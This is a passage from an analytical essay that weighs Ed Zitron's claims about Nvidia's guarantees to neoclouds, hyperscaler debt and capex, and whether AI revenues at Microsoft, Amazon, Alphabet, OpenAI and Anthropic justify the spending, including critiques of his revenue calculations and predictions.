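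Zitron, who tells this history in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, thought Nvidia was much safer than Lucent. It had more than $56 billion in cash and only $8.4 billion of long-term debt, and it had not lent CoreWeave the money to buy its chips. When Winstar failed, Lucent lost the money it had lent and its future sales to Winstar. If CoreWeave had failed in 2025, Nvidia would have lost a customer and a small investment, but it would already have been paid for the chips. Tully also thought the comparison with Lucent went too far, because Lucent's customers were piling up equipment they did not use.

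### Nvidia's memo

Nvidia defended itself in November 2025 in a seven-page memo that soon leaked to a reporter at Barron's. The company said it did not use special-purpose entities, separate companies of the kind Enron had used to hide its debts, and had given one guarantee, worth at most $860 million. It also said that it did not rely on vendor financing and that customers took 53 days on average to pay.

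The 53-day figure is consistent with Nvidia's accounts. Customers owed it about $33 billion, or 53 days of sales, at the end of a quarter in which it sold $57 billion of products. This is good evidence that Nvidia was not quietly giving its customers years to pay. It doesn't show where the customers got the money, which was Zitron's main concern.

Zitron accepted in December that Nvidia was not committing fraud, but he pointed out that Nvidia had written that it did "not disclose" any vendor financing, which is different from not having any. His better objection was that Nvidia was putting $2 billion into a special-purpose company that would borrow money, buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them to Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia had announced the arrangement, so it was not hiding debt as Enron did, but it was helping to finance a buyer of its own chips. Zitron was less careful when he wrote that Nvidia was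 not "backstopping CoreWeave's business", because he described the $6.3 billion promise in the same sentence.

Zitron also asked where the chips were. Huang had said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which Zitron estimated would need 15.6 gigawatts of power. Zitron struggled to find even a million of them in announced projects. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said his company might have chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. But hyperscalers do not publish lists of where their GPUs are, so a search of announcements cannot show that millions were sitting in warehouses.

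The memo was partly a reply to Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008. Burry accused Nvidia's customers of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of GPUs over too many years.

### Nvidia's guarantees in 2026

Nvidia's customer base broadened over the following year. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts sales to hyperscalers at $60.1 billion for the quarter to October 2026. Sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses were $47.5 billion, up 195%. The reported growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of data centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56% in a year. Nvidia had wanted to rely less on hyperscalers, but many of its new customers were neoclouds that could not buy without loans.

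In an April 2026 interview, Huang said of CoreWeave, "If we didn't help CoreWeave exist, they would not exist", and he said much the same of two other neoclouds, Nebius and Nscale. In *The Hater's Guide To NVIDIA (Part 2)*, Zitron took this as support for his revised view that Nvidia had found a way to get the benefits of vendor financing while lenders and neoclouds carried the risk.

By July 2026, Nvidia was carrying a good deal of the risk itself. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* adds up Nvidia's commitments, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, breaks the total down into more than $7 billion of investments in AI cloud companies and up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments. Some of these require Nvidia to pay a landlord if a data centre's tenant defaults, and others require it to buy computing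 capacity. The table compares Nvidia's commitments with Lucent's customer financing. The figures for late 2025 cover only the guarantee in the memo and the promise to CoreWeave.

| | Lucent, around 1999 | Nvidia, late 2025 | Nvidia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for customers | $8.1bn | $7.2bn | up to $164.5bn |
| As a share of annual revenue | 21% | 3% | 43% |
| In months of net profit | 20 | less than 1 | 8 |

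*Nvidia's revenue and profit are at the rate of the latest quarter.*

Relative to its sales, Nvidia had promised its customers about twice as much as Lucent had. But Nvidia was far more profitable, and eight months of its earnings would have covered the whole sum. It would also have to pay most of the money only if tenants defaulted or capacity went unsold. Zitron's judgement that Nvidia ran much less risk than Lucent was sound in December 2025, but it needed more qualification by August 2026.

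Nvidia's managers had begun to worry as well, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026). Huang told his finance team that the big cloud providers planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more chip wafers and memory on order than it needed. He asked for a way to judge whether the guarantees were worth giving, and by the end of August Nvidia had paused some deals. It had also reduced its support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio after its finance chief, Colette Kress, became sceptical. In October Huang told neocloud executives to make their customers pay in advance.

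The retreat was only partial. Nvidia had taken part in a record 129 venture capital deals in the past year, up from 49 in 2023. In September it was talking to insurers about loans backed by its chips, according to Dina's *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (2026). Even the reduced Ohio guarantee was worth $105 billion, though Kress said it would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reported. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there.

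Nvidia's orders from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter. At the rate Nvidia spent that quarter on the products it sold, $390 billion would last more than three years, or much less if sales kept doubling. But a slowdown at the hyperscalers would now leave Nvidia with chips to pay for as well as customers to support.

US regulators opened an investigation into Nvidia's accounting in November. Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*, reports that Kress had questioned in the spring how Nvidia chose which borrowers to support and how it valued its guarantees. The investigation's precise focus was unclear, and it could end without charges, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). The investigation is not yet evidence that Zitron was wrong to clear Nvidia of fraud.

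### The hyperscalers start to borrow

Zitron wrote in December 2025 that Nvidia's largest customers were "increasingly unable to afford its GPUs". This was an exaggeration for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which together made $350 billion in annual profit, but they were starting to borrow heavily. Zitron calculated that by the summer of 2026 the four companies owed $557 billion, up from about $250 billion in March 2022. He added that Amazon and Alphabet were spending more cash than they took in. The four companies' combined debt was still only about 19 months of profit at their 2025 rate, whereas CoreWeave had no profits.

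He also gives a figure of $1.35 trillion, which he attributes to the newspaper Nikkei, for the four companies' "off-balance sheet debt". The word "debt" is misleading because, by Zitron's own description, the figure includes data centres and GPUs that suppliers have yet to deliver, along with borrowing by separate companies set up to own them. A company that has agreed to rent a building from 2028 will have to pay the rent, but it has not borrowed anything. Zitron cites $811 billion of contracted future spending at Google and $237 billion of non-cancellable commitments at Meta. He accepts that the accounting is legitimate. The commitments matter to his argument mainly because they make it harder for the hyperscalers to cut spending quickly if AI disappoints.

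Demand for hyperscalers' bonds was weakening. A $25 billion hyperscaler bond sale in July drew orders for 1.6 times the amount on offer, according to Bloomberg figures that Zitron quotes, while sales by financially strong US companies had averaged about four times. Google had earlier attracted about $100 billion of orders for $20 billion of bonds. Orders in July still exceeded the bonds on offer, so the hyperscalers faced higher borrowing costs rather than a shortage of money.

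The hyperscalers will probably need to borrow much more. Zitron quotes an estimate by Herman Chan of Bloomberg Intelligence that they will have to raise $1.5 trillion in investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, over five years to keep up with their planned spending. That is about $300 billion a year, roughly what Zitron's four companies had added to their debt in more than four years, although some new bonds replace old ones. OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, so its landlord's lenders wanted Nvidia's backing. If OpenAI could not pay for its Ohio data centre, Nvidia might have to pay instead, probably while its own chip sales were falling.

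## Do AI revenues justify what the hyperscalers spend?

Hyperscalers can borrow for years, but AI eventually has to earn enough to pay for the chips. In *The Hater's Guide*, Zitron compared each company's planned spending for 2025 with its AI revenue.

| | Planned capex, 2025 | AI revenue | Where the revenue figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80bn | $13bn | Company statement, annualised, January 2025 |
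| Amazon | $105bn | $5bn | Analyst's estimate |
| Alphabet | $75bn | $7.7bn | Bank of America estimate |
| Meta | $72bn | $2bn to $3bn | Company's figure in court papers, and higher estimates |
| Total | $332bn | up to $28.7bn | |

On these figures, the four companies were spending nearly $12 for every dollar of AI revenue. Microsoft's $13 billion is the most reliable of the revenue figures, though it is annualised. About $10 billion of it came from OpenAI, which paid a discounted rate that roughly covered the cost of running the servers but left little for buying them. Zitron therefore counts only the other $3 billion as real AI revenue.

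The $7.7 billion figure for Alphabet seems to be a misreading. In the passage Zitron quotes, the Bank of America analyst forecasts $7.7 billion for a whole segment, of which AI is only a part. He expects $4.2 billion from AI subscriptions, with $3.1 billion from consumers and $1.1 billion from Google's office software. That is probably too low a figure for Alphabet's AI revenue, because it leaves out the computing that Google rents to AI developers. The Amazon estimate was also too low. Barclays later put Amazon's 2025 AI revenue at $9.6 billion, as Zitron reported in *The AI Demand Bubble*, a newsletter from summer 2026.

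### Spreading the cost

The twelve-to-one ratio compares one year's revenue with spending on equipment that will earn money for several years. If the hyperscalers use the equipment for six years, the $332 billion comes to about $55 billion a year, or roughly two dollars of cost for each dollar of revenue. Over four years, it is $83 billion a year, or nearly three to one. Neither figure includes electricity, staff or interest, so Zitron's claim that the hyperscalers were losing money on AI in 2025 still holds.

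Two other adjustments favour the companies. Some of Amazon's capex goes on warehouses. Meta sells almost no AI, but it makes 99% of its revenue from advertising, and any improvement that AI brings to its adverts would appear there. Zitron dismisses such gains because the companies do not put a number on them. The companies should publish one, but the gains could exist without it.

Spreading the cost of equipment over several years gives the hyperscalers more time to find the revenue but doesn't remove the need for it, which favours Zitron's argument. If a company spends the same amount every year on equipment with a six-year life, the depreciation from each year's purchases adds up. By the sixth year, the annual charge against its profits equals a full year's spending.

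How much time the hyperscalers have to earn back their spending depends on how long a GPU stays useful, which Michael Burry and Nvidia were debating in November 2025. A chip can stop being worth the electricity long before it stops working, because newer chips do more work for the same power and rents for older ones fall, as the H100's had. Spread over three years, the $332 billion becomes $111 billion a year, almost four times the revenue. The argument for a longer useful life is that older chips can move from training models to inference, and that customers who cannot get new chips will rent old ones. Lenders seemed to accept this in August 2026, when they gave CoreWeave a loan that outlasts its customers' contracts by about two years. But they were lending during a shortage, and old chips would probably be the first to stand idle if it ended.

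### The comparison with Amazon Web Services

Zitron's readers often tell him that Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost money at first too. AWS began renting out storage and computing in 2006 and had revenue of more than $100 billion in 2024.

Zitron answers mainly by comparing the scale of spending. He takes all of Amazon's capex for 2014, $4.9 billion, adjusts it for inflation to $6.76 billion, and assumes that Amazon spent that much on AWS every year for ten years. The total is $67.6 billion, less than the $83 billion Amazon spent in 2024 alone. The assumption favours his opponents because it overstates spending on AWS, since much of the money went on shops and warehouses. The ten-year total is nearly two-thirds of Amazon's planned spending for 2025. Zitron mistakenly writes that it is less than one-fifteenth, which is true of a single year's $6.76 billion.

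He also argues that AWS met an obvious need, because companies were already running websites on their own machines and Amazon offered them a cheaper and easier way to do it. Generative AI, in his view, is just another cloud feature, with few uses. But the need for AWS was not obvious to everyone. In a 2006 article that he quotes, an analyst saw no return from Amazon's new services "for the foreseeable future". AWS made $189 million in revenue in 2008, two years after its launch, while OpenAI reached $10 billion, annualised, less than three years after it released ChatGPT. Demand for AI grew much faster than demand for AWS, but so did the spending, and AWS is no precedent for recovering $332 billion a year.

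### Spending and revenue since 2025

The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, nearly a quarter more than Zitron's total. Fortune reported in October that for 2026 Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total as much as $740 billion.

The hyperscalers still say little about what AI earns them. Microsoft reported annualised AI revenue of $37 billion for the quarter to March 2026 and gave no new figure the quarter after. In July 2025 Zitron had guessed that Microsoft had stopped updating its earlier figure of $13 billion because AI revenue was not growing. That revenue had almost tripled by the time Microsoft next gave a figure.

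OpenAI and Anthropic publish more. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and about $9 billion at the end of the year. It passed $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic had expected to earn a little over $15 billion in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn't look like there's an AI bubble*. It reported $4.8 billion for the first quarter and projected $10.9 billion for the second, which would meet the full-year forecast in six months.

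OpenAI's growth is harder to follow because its headline figure changed. Reports in September 2026 put its annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the real figure was $20 billion lower, because the higher one counted sales through partners in full. The Wall Street Journal still put it at about $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic always counts such sales in full. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) explains that if a customer pays $100 for Claude models through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI normally records only its own share of certain partner sales. According to Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026), OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, reportedly told staff in April that Anthropic's method inflated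 its figure by about $8 billion. Subtracting that amount would change which company was ahead that spring, but Anthropic's revenue would still have grown severalfold in a year.

OpenAI's losses remained large in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, The Next Web reported. Zitron rejects the claim that Anthropic had a profitable quarter in 2026. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, published in Where's Your Ed At, he suggests that the company could have counted annual commitments early or cut back on training. He does not show that it did either, and both possibilities need to be checked in audited accounts.

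Much of the new revenue came from AI agents, which Zitron had dismissed but which now do substantial paid work, mainly in programming. When he wrote in July 2025 that they would never work, he had decent evidence that they worked badly. Research by the software company Salesforce had found that agents completed 58% of single-step tasks and 35% of longer ones, and an OpenAI demonstration had produced a map with a baseball stadium in the Gulf of Mexico. His mistake was to treat these faults as permanent. Evans (2026) noted that by the summer of 2026 Salesforce's own technology chief was explaining how the company used coding agents. Luu describes making a new text-matching engine with a few minutes of human effort, and estimates that programmers would once have charged more than $1 million for the job.

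### Two large customers

By 2026 Zitron could no longer say that cloud companies earned little from AI, so he asked who was paying them. In *The AI Demand Bubble* he argues that most of their AI revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the hyperscalers help to fund. The table uses the bank estimates he quotes, from Barclays for Amazon, UBS for Alphabet and Wells Fargo for Microsoft.

| | AI revenue | From OpenAI and Anthropic | Capex |
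|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | $31.6bn | $23.1bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $63.9bn | $35.6bn | up to $205bn |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $34.5bn | about $24bn | $115.9bn |

*Alphabet's AI revenue is the two developers' spending plus sales through Vertex, Google's platform for renting AI models.*

The $130 billion total is about five times what Zitron counted for the same three companies a year earlier. Amazon's ratio of capex to AI revenue fell from 14 to 7. Zitron thinks only a "mark" would take comfort from that, and the gap between the two did widen in dollars, from $122 billion to $188 billion.

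Comparing revenue with depreciation is fairer here too. The four hyperscalers' 2025 spending and 2026 plans total about $1.15 trillion, or $192 billion a year if depreciated over six years. That is one and a half times the $130 billion in AI revenue, compared with a ratio of two to one for the 2025 figures alone. Depreciated over four years, the spending is $288 billion a year, more than twice the revenue. This calculation makes the companies look worse by treating all capex as AI spending and counting no AI revenue for Meta, but it again leaves out running costs.

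OpenAI and Anthropic account for about $83 billion of the $130 billion, or 64%, while Zitron says more than 70%. The estimates support him on Amazon and roughly on Microsoft, but his figure for Google is his own guess, and the UBS numbers give 56%. He gets a higher share for Google by adding Vertex sales of Anthropic's models. That is a reasonable measure of what Google would lose if Anthropic failed, but a poor measure of demand, because a bank that rents Claude through Google is as much an AI customer as one that buys it from Anthropic.

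Zitron concludes that demand from customers other than the two developers is less than $30 billion across the three clouds, but the estimates for Amazon and Google alone come to almost $37 billion. For the companies' 2027 financial years, he gives total AI revenue of $304 billion, with $197 billion from the two developers. The remaining $107 billion, from other customers, is hard to reconcile with his claim that analysts expect no broad demand.

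Microsoft plays down its dependence on the two developers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that 90% of cloud revenue came from other customers, but Microsoft counts office software and part of LinkedIn as cloud. Wells Fargo estimated that the two developers provided 23% of revenue at Azure, the business that rents out computing, and would provide 35% a year later.

Zitron also says that the three hyperscalers have put $77 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, far more than they get back in revenue. The estimates contradict this, since the two developers would pay the hyperscalers about $83 billion in roughly a year. But the hyperscalers put in most of the $77 billion during 2026, so they were supplying a large part of the money they then recorded as sales.

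The two developers' customers could cover more of the bill by then than in 2025, but the bill is growing too. According to Zitron, OpenAI expects to spend $750 billion on computing over three and a half years, an average of $214 billion a year. That is more than four times its annualised revenue in November 2026. Unless its sales grow several times over, it will need investors to cover most of the difference.

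### Zitron's sums on Anthropic

Zitron has argued that Anthropic's revenue figures cannot be trusted. In March 2026 its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that revenue had exceeded $5 billion "to date". In *The Beginning Of History*, Zitron divided each annualised figure published since January 2025 by twelve and filled the gaps with estimates. This gave him $6.66 billion up to early March and $3.64 billion for 2025 alone. News outlets had reported $4.5 billion for 2025, and he concluded that somebody was misleading the outlets.

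Both gaps have ordinary explanations. According to a forum thread started by latinodev, Reuters reported that Rao's figure covered 2023 to December 2025, so it left out the large sales of early 2026. flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* (2026), a blog post defending Zitron, relies on the same mistaken end date when it argues that Anthropic would have had to earn almost nothing before December.

The 2025 shortfall came from date errors. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who runs Understanding AI, checked the spreadsheet behind the sum, and Luu quotes his findings. Zitron had left out 1 to 10 February, counted 1 to 10 March twice, treated the two months from 21 August as one, and skipped the last days of October. Restoring the missing autumn weeks, at the $5 billion to $7 billion annual rates Anthropic reported around then, adds $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion and brings the total to between $4.2 billion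 and $4.4 billion, close to the figure Zitron disbelieved. The newsletter also contains an error, as the subtotal and the four estimates Zitron lists add up to $6.05 billion, not $6.66 billion.

He later found Anthropic's $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 hard to reconcile with its annualised figures, but they fit well once their timing is taken into account. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adds twelve months of subscriptions, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison quotes. Each figure therefore describes the previous four weeks and is slightly out of date, because the company is growing so fast. Moving the figures published from December to May back two weeks and drawing straight lines between them gives about $4.8 billion for the quarter.

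Zitron's general dislike of annualised revenue is easier to defend. In *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, published in The Information, Peers complained that the use of annualised figures was "getting old" and wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to go public so that investors could see proper accounts. An anonymous Hacker News commenter, simianwords, says that Zitron refused to fix another calculation that Lee had criticised, but this is weak evidence of how he responded.

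### Cursor and Dan Luu's review

Luu's 2026 review covers Zitron's forecasts more widely. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the newsletters it pointed to. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread or that nobody could test. A Reddit critic had counted a forecast of OpenAI's collapse as a failure, but Luu left it out because Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. He judged Zitron wrong on nearly all the remaining predictions, and thought the reasoning was usually wrong as well.

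Luu says his post almost certainly contains errors, and after publication he corrected one about which OpenAI model Zitron had meant. A chatbot's list is also not a random sample. But his evidence on the health of the big companies is solid. In the first half of 2026, revenue grew by 30% at Meta, 23% at Alphabet and 18% at Microsoft. Those figures are evidence against the claim that the companies were dying, but they don't show that AI spending pays, and Meta's operating profit grew by only 10%.

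Cursor is the more awkward case for Zitron. In July 2025 he called its growth a mirage and thought its revenue was unlikely to last. He later claimed it had no realistic buyer and implied it would not fetch even $10 billion, but Luu reports that it sold for $60 billion. Zitron may still have been right about its costs. Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic* cites several sources who said Cursor was spending more than its entire revenue on access to AI models. A buyer may pay $60 billion for a company that loses money, but Zitron had thought the losses would put buyers off.

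The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* says that Zitron supported the same conclusion by pointing to weak economics in 2024 and 2025, then by alleging fraud in 2026. This is partly fair, since *The AI Demand Bubble* does accuse the hyperscalers of misleading investors, but its main argument is economic and concerns how few customers they have.

Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* reports that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. He also told the magazine that, without the "insane financialization", large language models were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. Anthropic alone passed that annual rate in April 2026.
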